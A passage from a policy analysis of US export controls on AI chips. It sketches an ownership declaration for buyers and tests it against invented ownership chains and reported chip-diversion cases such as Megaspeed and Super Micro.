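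The buyer would have to sign, because an American distributor that passes on a customer's lie in good faith has not lied. BIS already has a model in the Statement by Ultimate Consignee and Purchaser. The signer probably lives in Singapore, however, and extradition is slow and uncertain. BIS could put the company on the Entity List much faster. Local courts might also help, since a government that does not enforce American export rules may still punish people for deceiving a supplier. In February 2025, Singapore charged three people with fraud in a case that prosecutors linked to $390 million of server transactions.

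Penalties for false declarations would make hidden ownership more expensive without ending it. Mr Zhao is prepared to smuggle servers, so he would probably lie on a form too. But he needs help from people who stand to gain much less, such as the clerk who lends her name for a small yearly fee. She might be happy to appear on a share register, which is legal, but refuse to sign a declaration that could send her to prison. Smugglers could find someone else, but they would have to pay more.

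### What the filing could look like

The declaration sketched below is invented, but it builds on existing rules. Its central question could use the November rule's phrase "any direct or indirect ownership or control", which Johnson (2026) quotes in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*. The buyer would complete the declaration, and the seller would attach it to the licence application or, if the sale needed no licence, send it to BIS ten working days before shipment.

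| Part | What the buyer would enter |
|---|---|
| Buyer | Legal name, any earlier names, registration number, date formed, headquarters, and who is paying |
| Goods | Model, quantity, delivery address, and serial numbers when known |
| Owners | Every person or company with 10 percent or more, directly or through other companies |
| Chain | Every company between the buyer and those owners, with its country and the size of each stake |
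| Listed parties | Any stake held by a party on the Entity List, however small |
| Control | Anyone else who can appoint or remove directors, approve or block orders, or direct the use of the chips |
| Nominees | Whether any shareholder or director acts for another person, and for whom |
| Identity | For each person: date of birth, nationality, country of residence and a copy of a passport |
| Signature | A director's signature, with the penalty for a false answer printed above it |

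The first row includes the company's formation date and source of funds because exporters are already supposed to check them. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai describes BIS guidance under which exporters check whether a customer was in business before October 2022, where its funds come from, and whether its ultimate beneficial owner has ties to a Country Group D:5 country.

The control question is meant to identify people like Ms Ong, who runs Tembusu without owning any of it. It should list specific powers, since a director asked only whether anyone "controls" the company could give an honest but useless answer. Ordinary bank loans would need an exemption, or many of Singapore's banks would appear in the database.

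Many anti-money-laundering rules use a threshold of 25 percent. A 10 percent threshold would raise the maximum number of owners a company could have to report from four to ten. Listing six more names is not a great burden for a company buying millions of dollars' worth of servers, though tracing owners through a long chain of companies may be. Companies listed on a recognised stock exchange could enter the exchange, their ticker symbol and any large shareholders they have already had to disclose.

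The buyer would report any change in its owners within 30 days for as long as it kept the chips. Without this duty, Mr Zhao could buy Tembusu from a respectable Singaporean a week after the servers arrived, and the Singaporean's name would stay on the file. Enforcement would be difficult because the buyer would already have its servers and may never need another licence. BIS could at least refuse the next order from anyone who had failed to report a change.

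BIS's licensing and enforcement staff would read the declarations, as would federal prosecutors and the intelligence analysts who help with licence reviews. Customs officers in Malaysia or Singapore could ask for the owners behind a particular shipment. A public database would let journalists and rival exporters search for hidden links, but it would also expose the home countries and business interests of people who had done nothing wrong, and some legitimate buyers would go elsewhere. The seller needs the names and percentages for its own checks but not the passport copies, which the buyer could upload directly to BIS.

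Even if BIS adopted all this, an American seller could still supply the two companies that Haslam describes without any export filing, because they are in California. The CNAS draft might not cover such a sale either, because it applies to transfers that involve a foreign entity or place. Closing this gap would mean requiring filings for some domestic sales, and Congress might need to give BIS new powers to do that.

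### One ownership chain under four tests

The choice of threshold matters. In an invented example, a Singapore company called Meranti Compute wants to buy servers. Its Malaysian founder, Mr Rahman, owns 40 percent, and Angsana, a company in the British Virgin Islands, owns the other 60 percent. A Chinese firm on the Entity List owns 70 percent of Angsana, and Ms Lin, a Chinese national, owns 30 percent.

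The usual way to work out an indirect stake is to multiply along the chain:

- The listed firm has 70 percent of 60 percent, which is 42 percent of Meranti.
- Ms Lin has 30 percent of 60 percent, which is 18 percent.
- Mr Rahman has his 40 percent directly.

Meranti would report the listed firm and Mr Rahman under a 25 percent threshold, and would also report Ms Lin under a 10 percent threshold.

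But a form that asked only for human owners would have no line for the listed firm, because it is a company. The buyer would have to look for the people behind the firm and multiply the stakes at each level to work out each person's share of Meranti. Someone would need almost 60 percent of the listed firm to hold 25 percent of Meranti, and about 24 percent of the firm to hold 10 percent. If the firm's largest shareholder owned half of it, his stake in Meranti would be 21 percent. A form that asked only about people and shares, with a 25 percent threshold, would then list only Mr Rahman. Every answer would be true, and BIS would see a Singapore company with a Malaysian owner. The sketch above avoids this by asking for companies as well as people.

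The Affiliates Rule uses a different method, applying its 50 percent test one link at a time. BIS (2025) also counts stakes held by unlisted companies that are themselves restricted because of who owns them. The listed firm owns 70 percent of Angsana, which makes Angsana restricted. Angsana's whole 60 percent stake in Meranti therefore counts, which makes Meranti restricted too. Multiplying the two stakes would give the listed firm only 42 percent of Meranti, too little to meet the test.

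This gives the more sensible answer. Multiplying the stakes measures how much of Meranti's profit would reach the listed firm, but it is a poor measure of control. With 70 percent of Angsana, the listed firm can ordinarily choose Angsana's directors, who vote Angsana's entire 60 percent stake in Meranti. The listed firm would therefore receive 42 percent of Meranti's profits but could decide everything there that needs a simple majority, including where the servers go.

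The headquarters test gives the same result. The listed firm is at the top of a chain of majority stakes and has its headquarters in China, so Meranti has a Chinese ultimate parent. Because Meranti is in Singapore, the seller needs a licence anyway, but the parent would still matter to the officer who reviews the application. If Meranti were in Germany, the test would decide whether BIS received an application at all.

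### The same 60 percent in three pieces

Without Angsana, Mr Rahman would keep his 40 percent, and three unrelated companies would own 20 percent each. One is the listed firm, and the other two are Chinese companies that are not on any list.

A form with a 25 percent threshold would name only Mr Rahman, even if it covered companies. A form with a 10 percent threshold would name all four shareholders. If BIS multiplied stakes through the three companies, the 10 percent form would also name anyone who owned at least half of one of them, because half of 20 percent is 10. The 25 percent form would miss even someone who owned one of the companies outright, because that person's stake would be only 20 percent.

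The headquarters test no longer helps. Chinese companies together own most of Meranti, but no single company has a majority, so on an ordinary reading it has no parent, and its own headquarters is in Singapore. The Affiliates Rule would not apply either, since the only listed owner has 20 percent. BIS's warning about large minority stakes would help only if the exporter knew about this stake.

If all three companies were on the Entity List, their combined 60 percent stake would bring Meranti under the Affiliates Rule.

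| Test | Through Angsana | Three holders, one listed | Three holders, all listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 percent threshold | Listed firm, Mr Rahman | Mr Rahman | Mr Rahman |
| 10 percent threshold | Listed firm, Mr Rahman, Ms Lin | All four shareholders | All four shareholders |
| 50 percent rule by multiplying | Not caught (42) | Not caught (20) | Caught (60) |
| 50 percent rule link by link | Caught | Not caught (20) | Caught (60) |
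| Headquarters test | Chinese parent | No parent | No parent |

The first two rows assume that the buyer must report companies as well as people. The last column gives the best reason not to copy the 25 percent threshold from anti-money-laundering rules. Blacklisted companies would own most of Meranti, so the Affiliates Rule would restrict it once that rule is back in force, but a truthful form using that threshold would name only a Malaysian businessman.

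A 10 percent threshold is also unsafe on its own, because six listed companies with 9 percent each would together own 54 percent of Meranti without any of them reaching it. The sketch therefore includes a question about listed owners with stakes of any size. This adds very little work for honest buyers, since most have no listed owners, though they would have to know their smaller shareholders well enough to be sure.

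This assumes that the three holders are unrelated. If they had agreed to vote together, or all held their shares for Mr Zhao, he would control 60 percent of Meranti, and no threshold would reveal it. BIS would have to rely on Meranti's director being afraid to lie in answering the questions about control and nominees.

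## The case that owners' names would add little

No one has drafted a rule requiring chip filings to name owners, and no one seems to have published a full case against one. The doubts come from arguments about related questions. The US-China Business Council, which represents about 270 American companies that do business in China, objected to the Affiliates Rule in its *Comment on Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates*. It would prefer BIS to investigate dangerous affiliates itself and put them on the Entity List, and it calls leaving that work to companies "inherently ineffective and unreliable". Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group that supports the chip controls, wrote in a letter on BIS's budget that countering smugglers who use shell companies requires more officers on the ground and better computer systems. Both groups want the government to do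 more of the investigating, though the council has a commercial interest in lighter rules and the advocacy group wants stricter enforcement.

### A name that belongs to someone else

Anyone willing to smuggle servers can probably find a relative, an employee or a business partner to pose as the owner. The stand-in's real passport and matching entry in the company register might even make a licensing officer trust the buyer more.

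Owners can also change quickly on paper. Kharon, a company that sells ownership research, describes a man who handed his whole company to two associates on 1 October 2025, two days after BIS announced the Affiliates Rule. Smuggling networks also keep moving to new intermediaries, so the Entity List covers fewer of them if it stops growing, according to *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS. BIS made 465 entries in 2023 but none between 9 October 2025 and late July 2026, according to a 2026 letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee. Comparing owners' names with that list would mostly find smugglers who were active before the additions stopped.

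Still, the transfer that Kharon describes left a trail, because the new owners were close to the old one, and Kharon noticed the connection. BIS would have had the same clue if it had held dated declarations from September and October. A change of shareholder also doesn't make a sale legal. Kharon quotes BIS guidance that a company acting as a front for a listed one would probably still be breaking the rules. But a stranger recruited for a fee leaves much less of a trail than a friend does. If a careful smuggler chose a stand-in well, the form would probably fail at the time of sale. Its value would then depend on the threat of punishment and on what investigators could do with the name later.

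### The tenant in the data centre

The owner of a chip may never use it. A customer in China can rent processors in Malaysia over the internet, as Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) explains. Concern about this prompted a bill to let BIS control remote access, which Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) describes. If a Malaysian family owned a data centre in Johor and truthfully said so, its filing would raise no concerns, whoever rented the machines. Customers also change more often than owners. One might rent thousands of chips for three months, finish training a model and leave before BIS had any reason to investigate.

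BIS could ask the tenants the same question. In 2024 the Commerce Department proposed making American cloud companies and their foreign resellers identify their foreign customers and the customers' beneficial owners. The *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* defined a beneficial owner as a person who exercises substantial control over the customer or owns at least 25 percent of it, which would include someone with control but no shares, like Ms Ong. The proposal would have left out a Malaysian data centre that was not reselling an American company's service. The November 2026 rule does cover large rentals by such operators, but whether it applies depends on where the tenant or its parent company is headquartered.

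The rental argument works against a form that asks only about the buyer's owners, but it is weaker when a hidden owner also chooses the tenants. Someone who secretly controls a data centre can give computing time to anyone he likes and keep false customer records. Knowing who he is would help BIS decide which operators' records to check.

### A truthful filing and a later resale

Tembusu's owner could give her real name, take delivery and sell the servers to a smuggler a month later. She would have no trouble finding a buyer. Grunewald and Fist cite news reports in which Chinese resellers and start-ups said controlled chips were straightforward to get, and one smuggler reportedly handled a $120 million order for servers containing 2,400 of Nvidia's H100 chips. She might decide to sell only after she had signed the form, in which case screening her beforehand could not have detected the plan.

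Besides their proposed transfer reports, Grunewald and Fist want chip exporters to write detailed plans for checking customers and share them confidentially with BIS and congressional committees, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs New AI Chip Notification Requirement, Whistleblower Program, Researchers Say* (2025). They accept that this would be expensive but think chip companies can afford it.

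A notification rule would mainly produce reports from honest resellers. Sending the servers from Singapore to China already requires a licence, and a seller who ignores that requirement is unlikely to send in a notice. But the original filing would give BIS someone to ask about missing servers even if Tembusu's owner had dissolved the company, which might make her hesitate to send them to China. Somebody would still have to notice that the servers were missing, which usually requires a visit.

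### Who would read the forms and visit the buyers?

BIS has few officials abroad. It had 11 export control officers overseas in fiscal years 2022 and 2023, and 12 in June 2025, when it wanted 30, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025). By July 2026 it had 25 enforcement officials overseas and was asking for 65, BIS's head told Congress (Kessler 2026, *FY27 BIS Budget*). The Singapore office covers eight countries, from Vietnam to New Zealand, according to BIS's *ECO: Singapore*.

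These officers do most of BIS's end-use checks, in which an official visits a foreign buyer to see whether it is genuine and whether the goods are where they should be. BIS completed 1,840 checks in 73 countries in the year to September 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. Only 54 took place before the goods shipped, when a suspicious owner's name would be most useful.

BIS also struggles to follow up on what it already collects. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) examined checks on goods sent to China and Hong Kong. In fiscal year 2024, BIS made 174 such checks against about 1.79 million exports. Most of those exports were probably harmless, so the low rate is less worrying than how BIS handled the checks. Of the 642 it selected over five years, 99 were still open in its system,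 including 23 that officers had never carried out. BIS's managers learned of the backlog only from the auditors.

An earlier audit, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026), examined checks related to Russia and Belarus. Staff described searching millions of shipping records by hand, often in spreadsheets. BIS's case system could not merge data from several sources or automatically flag risky shipments. This is a serious problem for the idea of linking six companies through one owner, which requires a database that can run the search. Staff were also supposed to put buyers on an internal watch list when a check could not establish that they were genuine. Of 94 such buyers, staff never added 15 and added another 19 only after the auditors asked.

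Ownership disclosure would send more filings to an agency that is already slow. BIS processed about 30,500 licence applications in 2025 and took 62 days on average. It notes that this is within the 90-day legal benchmark and close to the 2024 average of 60 days. Warren gives an average of 38 days for 2023. Timura and Toussaint (2026) write in *Opportunities Amid The Challenges Of Trump's BIS Shake-Up* that processing times are the longest in more than 30 years. Staff turnover of nearly 20 percent contributed to the delays, according to a Bloomberg story that Transport Topics republished as *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*.

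More staff may not be enough if officials don't act on what they know. *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling* (CBS News, 2026) reports allegations by former officials that the department failed to act on evidence of smuggling. The parents of many overseas subsidiaries of Chinese companies are already publicly known, but FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, noted that BIS's May guidance on such subsidiaries mentioned no new means of enforcement.

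Supporters of disclosure can answer that an agency with too few investigators has the most to gain from better clues. BIS told the auditors that in almost 20 percent of its Russia-related checks, the officer either found signs of a violation or couldn't verify the buyer. So a few well-chosen visits can find a lot. BIS's watch list already flags people and companies that apply for licences, and could flag their owners too.

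One case in the Russia audit supports both sides. A company supposedly based in Hong Kong did not answer BIS's request for a visit and turned out to have no premises there. Its owner's name would have been useful, since BIS could not reach the company itself. But BIS's staff never nominated the company for the agency's public Unverified List, even though the officer who handled the case had recommended listing it.

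Dunlap, a former senior BIS agent quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *Larger BIS Budget Would Mean More Outreach, Enforcement* (2025), doubts that tracking features inside chips are ready and expects false alarms that would waste the agency's time. He thinks paperwork, end-use checks and tracing chips through the supply chain are more realistic. A sceptic could argue that owners' names would also produce false alarms that waste the agency's time.

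The staffing problem could ease. Congress increased BIS's budget by 23 percent for fiscal year 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027* reports that BIS requested $450 million and 1,077 positions for 2027, including 290 more enforcement agents. GAO, the congressional watchdog, reported that BIS had 585 funded positions in 2024 and found that it had no long-term workforce plan. If BIS gets the money, it should build a searchable system before it introduces the ownership form, because otherwise the names would go into the same spreadsheets.

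### How often would a warning be right?

The following numbers are invented. Suppose BIS receives 1,000 filings, 50 of them from diverters, and flags any filing with a suspicious owner. Suppose it flags 20 of the diverters' filings (40 percent) and wrongly flags 19 of the 950 honest ones (2 percent), perhaps because an owner shares a name with someone on a list. Then 20 of the 39 flags, or about half, would be right.

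Now suppose most diverters use stand-ins, and only 5 percent of their filings reveal anything suspicious. BIS would catch an average of 2.5 diverters but would still flag 19 honest buyers.

| | 40 percent reveal a suspicious owner | 5 percent do |
|---|---|---|
| Diverters flagged | 20 | 2.5 |
| Honest buyers flagged | 19 | 19 |
| Share of flags that are right | 51 percent | 12 percent |
| Diverters not flagged | 30 | 47.5 |
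| Share of unflagged filings that come from diverters | 3.1 percent | 4.9 percent |

Before any screening, 5 percent of the filings came from diverters. A flag in the right-hand column therefore still more than doubles the odds that a filing came from one. The absence of a flag lowers the risk only from 5 percent to 4.9 percent, so an officer would be mistaken to treat an unflagged owner as a reason to approve the sale.

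BIS's existing methods may do better than a 12 percent hit rate. Its Russia-related checks turned up problems almost 20 percent of the time, although that figure includes buyers it merely failed to verify. Following up on flags could also strain BIS's capacity. If each of the 39 flags in the better case led to a pre-shipment visit, BIS would need almost three-quarters as many pre-shipment visits as it made worldwide in fiscal year 2025.

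The result depends heavily on the rate of false flags, which dates of birth and passport numbers would help BIS reduce. If BIS could cut the rate from 2 percent to 0.5 percent, about 81 percent of flags would be right in the first case and 34 percent in the second. But if the rate stayed at 2 percent and only 10 of the 1,000 filings came from diverters, those figures would be about 17 percent and 2 percent.

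The calculation leaves out deterrence because it starts with 1,000 filings that buyers have already sent in. It therefore misses any smuggler who gave up because he would not sign or couldn't find a stand-in. Deterrence would also make the screening look worse. If the form deterred half the diverters and honest buyers took their places, BIS would flag 10 of the remaining 25 along with 19 or 20 honest buyers. Only about a third of its flags would be right, even though there would be 25 fewer diverters. Nobody seems to have measured this effect for chip buyers, and the nearest evidence comes from field tests of disclosure in other areas.

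The calculation also leaves out the later use of old filings. A stand-in who raises no suspicion in March may turn out in October to own three companies whose servers have disappeared. BIS would have missed her at the time of sale, but it could still use the passport number in her filings.

### The cost to honest buyers

In the example, 19 honest buyers would have to explain themselves to BIS, and the other 931 would still have to fill in the form. A new data centre may be paying for its building and power while it waits for servers. Some buyers would order less powerful chips from another country instead.

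The US-China Business Council says that when the Affiliates Rule made exporters trace owners, companies paused or ended sales well beyond the restricted firms because they could not get reliable ownership information. The affected customers included civilian hospitals in China with possible military ties, some of which faced delays in getting medical supplies. In the council's survey, 62 percent of member companies named checks on customers as a main difficulty in complying with export controls. However, the council was lobbying against the rule, which covered everything from microchips to laboratory reagents. A form for AI chips alone would affect far fewer buyers, and those buyers know their own owners better than an American exporter does.

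The council's proposed fix is fairly close to a declaration of ownership. For less sensitive goods, it would let an exporter rely for a year on company-register extracts, a report from a commercial data provider and the buyer's sworn statement that listed parties own less than half of the company. The statement would not name the owners, and BIS would not routinely receive it. But the council, which objects strongly to tracing owners, is willing to have the buyer sign it under penalty of perjury. BIS could also adopt the one-year period, so that a regular customer would complete the form once and then report only changes.

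Privacy is harder to fix. The 2024 cloud proposal would have had companies collect names, addresses, payment details, email addresses, telephone numbers and internet addresses, according to Mondaq's *Cloud Services Compliance*. A chip filing with passport copies would be more intrusive in some ways, and a leak would expose investors who had only bought part of a data-centre company. BIS could ask for less, but it would then mistake more people for someone else. If leaving out birth dates and passport numbers doubled the share of honest buyers wrongly flagged to 4 percent, 38 in the example would come under suspicion instead of 19.

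## Did hidden owners let the diverted chips through?

In most publicly known chip-diversion schemes, the buyer deceived the seller by lying about where the servers were going or what was in the boxes, not by hiding who owned the company. The big exception may be Megaspeed, a Singapore importer with complicated ownership. It accounts for more than a third of the computing power that investigators and journalists have publicly reported as diverted or missing, but nobody has yet shown that its chips went to China.

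### How much has reached China

*Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, gives the most detailed estimate. It estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had taken into China chips with the computing power of about 660,000 Nvidia H100s, roughly a third of the country's total. The 90 percent range is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Epoch AI combined two separate estimates. For the first, it added up the chips in indictments and news reports, then adjusted for allegations that might be wrong and for undetected smuggling, which gave a median of about 530,000. For the second, it multiplied the number of grey-market sellers in China by what each might sell, as Grunewald and Fist had done for 2024, and got about 700,000. The rough agreement is reassuring, but the first estimate depends on Epoch AI's assumption that investigators and reporters had found about a quarter of all diversion.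 Epoch AI based that share partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, and it considers anything from 10 to 80 percent plausible.

Customs figures also suggest a large flow of diverted chips. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Part of the $3.2 billion gap could have an innocent explanation, since countries often record goods in transit differently.

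Kondi produced a much smaller count from individual records. Using trade data from Southeast Asia, C4ADS found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India or Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million in total, or $268,000 per shipment, roughly the price of one server. Chinese government records showed that universities and research institutes bought another 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. Companies without credentials supplied these chips as part of larger contracts.

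C4ADS counted only chips that the records mentioned explicitly, so it almost certainly missed most of the trade. For example, it would miss chips that a smuggler declared as "adapters" on the customs form. The university purchases also show a limit of ownership disclosure. Yang (2026) reports in *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show* that some of the buyers were on US blacklists, and who runs a university is already public. But the last sale took place inside China, between parties who did not intend to report it to BIS.

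Two cases account for 89 percent of the roughly 282,000 H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's list of publicly alleged diversions. Epoch AI attributes 141,000 to the Super Micro case and 111,000 to Megaspeed.

### Megaspeed

Epoch AI quotes reporting that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors by November 2025, but that Nvidia had counted the equivalent of only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI values the missing 50,000 at about $1.7 billion. Some may have been in storage or on their way to a data centre, and Epoch AI's model includes the possibility that none went to China.

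The US government described its investigation of Megaspeed on 16 November 2026. The investigation began in 2024, and American officials visited the company with Singapore law enforcement in June 2025, according to CNA's *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). The American officials also interviewed Alice Huang, a Chinese citizen who was a Megaspeed executive. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, and the Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026).

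Singapore's police have found no offence so far and are still investigating, but they warned Ms Huang and barred her from returning to the country, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). Malaysia is investigating whether hardware that a Megaspeed subsidiary imported later left the country, as Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports.

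Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. In December 2025 it said that BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia had inspected it over six months and found no evidence of illegal transfers, according to China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026). Nvidia has said it investigated and debunked the claims. In November 2026 Megaspeed hired an American law firm to conduct a "comprehensive census" of its processors and check its compliance, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). If the firm finds all 136,000 processors, that will remove the main evidence of diversion but won't answer the questions about ownership.

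If Megaspeed had truthfully declared its owners with its first orders, BIS would have learned about them a year or more before it began investigating. The declaration could also have corrected a misleading impression of the company's age. Megaspeed began in 2015 as 7Road International and later changed its name, according to AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026), but the reporting that Epoch AI quotes dates its founding to 2023. A company registered in 2015 would pass an exporter's check for customers formed after October 2022, even if its chip business were new. Asking about former names and owners might have led someone to look further.

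If the declaration had shown an ultimate parent in China, it would have exposed any unlicensed sales after November 2023 as illegal. Chinese minority investors alone would not have made the sales illegal. If Megaspeed had lied on it, the Singapore police might now have a false statement to investigate.

The case also raises a problem for the exporter-led approach, because an exporter's executives can have conflicts of interest. China Money Network reports that in November 2026 Nvidia opened an investigation into its chief executive after he acknowledged a personal relationship with Ms Huang. Nvidia said it had no reason to believe that national security had suffered. Even if the relationship had no effect on any sale, a government official reading an ownership declaration would not have had that conflict.

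### The Super Micro case

In March 2026 US prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder and board member of the American server maker Super Micro, along with a manager in its Taiwan office and an outside broker. According to the US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a Southeast Asian company that prosecutors call Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion of servers from Super Micro in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors allege that the scheme sent at least $510 million worth of these servers to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone.

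The servers went from the United States to Taiwan and then to Company-1, which had them repacked in unmarked boxes. The paperwork named Company-1 as the end user. To support that claim, the defendants allegedly filled warehouses with thousands of dummy servers, which Super Micro's auditors inspected in August 2025. Surveillance cameras recorded two men using a hair dryer to loosen serial-number stickers and moving them onto the dummies before a Commerce Department inspection, which *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) dates to December 2025.

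Prosecutors have not publicly named Company-1 or its owners. If a local businessman owned it, BIS would probably have learned very little from his name. BIS might have learned more by asking who controlled the company. Liaw and the Taiwan manager, who both worked for the seller, allegedly told Company-1's executives what to order, so a truthful answer would have listed them as people who could direct the buyer's purchases. No one in the scheme would have answered truthfully, but a false answer would have given prosecutors a separate offence to pursue against Company-1's executives, who allegedly helped to prepare the false papers but are not among the three defendants.

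The case is also a problem for the other two positions. Super Micro's compliance team asked who the end user was and went to look at the servers, but the company's own executives allegedly arranged to deceive the team. The government's inspection faced the same trick, so sending more inspectors would help only if they did more than read serial numbers. An inspector who tried to switch on one of the dummy servers would have found that it was fake.

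### American buyers with known owners

The other big federal cases involve small American companies whose owners were easy to identify.

According to the US Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025), Hon Ning Ho, an American citizen, and Cham Li, a Chinese national living in California, owned and controlled Janford Realtor, a company in Tampa, Florida, that never sold a house. Prosecutors allege that they and two other people exported 400 Nvidia A100 chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand between October 2024 and January 2025. The authorities stopped two more exports, one of ten supercomputers containing H100s and one of 50 separate H200s. One of the four defendants owns an Alabama electronics company that supplied chips for the scheme.

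The group found customers in China before placing the orders, according to Fortune (2025). The group received more than $3.89 million from China, and SFist (2025) reports that nearly $4 million came from two Chinese companies registered in Hong Kong. The charges against the four are allegations.

Hao Global, a company near Houston, is the clearest case legally because it and its owner, Alan Hao Hsu, pleaded guilty in October 2025. According to the US Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million of H100s and H200s, falsely describing the goods and their recipients. More than $50 million from China helped pay for the chips. *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) quotes the chief federal prosecutor in Houston, who called Hao Global a shell company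 with "virtually no assets or resources".

The newest case concerns Earthmade Computer, a California company. The US Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) announced the arrest of its owner, Greg Lui, on 1 October. Prosecutors allege that in 2023 and 2024 Earthmade bought more than $300 million of servers and sent them to China through Malaysia and Singapore, using paperwork that listed permissible end users and destinations. In one order, Lui allegedly bought 27 servers for about $7.6 million. Kovar's *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (2026) reports that Earthmade received more than $176 million from two Malaysia-based shipping companies in ten months of 2024.

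A truthful ownership form would have named Ho and Li, Hsu, and Lui, but that would probably have been useless unless one of them already had a record. The disclosure rule would also have had to cover domestic sales.

The payments revealed more than the shareholdings. Shipping companies are normally paid to move servers, so two of them sending $176 million to a server reseller should worry anyone who sees the transfers. All three companies were buying with other people's money, and asking who was paying might have caught them. The sketched declaration includes that question, but a seller or a bank could ask it without an ownership filing. If a buyer lied about its funding, investigators could disprove its statement with a bank record.

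An earlier case fits the same pattern. In August 2025 the US Department of Justice accused two people of exporting chips to China for almost three years through ALX Solutions, their company in El Monte, California.

In at least one case, the sellers' checks stopped a sale. In March 2026 prosecutors charged Stanley Yi Zheng, who runs a company in Hong Kong, and two American businessmen, Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English. The three allegedly tried to buy 232 servers for $61.8 million, supposedly for a company in Thailand. The server maker, probably Super Micro, noticed that the Thai company was missing from the emails about its own order and that Zheng's company was based in China. The chip maker, probably Nvidia, was also suspicious, and the server maker put the order on hold and refunded the deposit, according to CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*.

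English allegedly tried again in April 2024, asking for 500 H100s for another Thai company and supplying a certificate that named it as the end user. Ownership declarations from the two Thai companies might have shown a connection. But the sellers could already see that the same American was behind both orders, and BIS had received an anonymous tip about him early that year. Nvidia said the men never got any of its chips.

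Since November 2025, prosecutors have announced at least five federal cases against 14 people and one company. Dennis adds up four of them to get $974 million, but that total mixes Janford's wire payments with the value of goods in the other cases, and it omits the Thai orders. In the Super Micro, Earthmade and Hao Global cases, defendants allegedly exported or tried to export at least $970 million of goods. Adding the blocked $61.8 million order brings this to about $1.03 billion. If everything Company-1 bought went to China, the total would be about $3 billion.

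### Servers labelled as adapters

The Hao Global case led investigators to a larger network, and to a company that did hide who was behind it. The details come from *Criminal Complaint* (Fox, 2025), a BIS agent's sworn statement against Benlin Yuan, who ran an IT company in Virginia. In May 2025, agents visited a New Jersey warehouse and saw workers covering Nvidia labels with labels for "Sandkyan", a brand that does not seem to exist. An invoice on one pallet named an Australian company as the buyer of 100 H200s.

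The agents then searched the export records of a New York shipping company. Since March, the company had reported shipments of "adapters" to an air-freight facility near Toronto's airport. It had left the export-control code blank and stated that no licence was needed. The records listed a Colorado company as the exporter, but its address was a co-working space where nobody had heard of it, and agents found no valid bank account or business activity. The contact person worked for a technology company in Shenzhen. One shipment was consigned to a Hong Kong logistics company that public financial records describe as part of the Shenzhen company's corporate network.

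Agents identified more of the people involved by holding the goods. A member of the network believed a thief had taken them and offered $1 million for their return, but wanted an inspection first. At least four of the six inspectors who came worked for Yuan's company, a subsidiary of a large IT firm in Beijing. BIS detained equipment worth about $30.3 million, including 91 boards with eight H200s each. Yuan and a second defendant, Fanyue Gong, have pleaded not guilty, according to The Wire China.

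The declaration sketched earlier would have missed the most suspicious company, the Colorado exporter, because it asks about the buyer's owners. The Hong Kong company was a buyer, but its connection to Shenzhen was already public. A rule for AI chips also would not have applied to a shipment of adapters. BIS would have had to ask for the exporter's owners on every shipment or notice the large number of adapters going to Toronto.

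On October 15, 2026, customs officers at Malaysia's main airport stopped 30 servers worth $12.2 million that were also falsely described in their papers, as electric components. The servers were in transit from one Asian country to another without the permit Malaysia requires, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026). Customs officials linked the shipment to a syndicate behind five smuggling attempts, including one in June with 72 servers.

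The officials have not named the sender, the final recipient or the Malaysian firm that handled the shipment, so nobody outside the investigation can say whether the owners were hidden. An inspection stopped the servers. A truthful description of the goods would have triggered the permit requirement, which the smugglers avoided before anyone could ask about owners. If they had filed an ownership declaration for an earlier leg of the journey, the names might now help investigators link the five attempts.

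### The Singapore server case

The Singapore investigation involves several companies that bought servers for resale. According to *Nvidia chips case* (Chua, 2026), servers made by Dell and Super Micro, which may have contained Nvidia chips, went to companies in Singapore and then to Malaysia. In July 2026 prosecutors charged four companies with false representation, and the authorities seized assets worth 56 million Singapore dollars.

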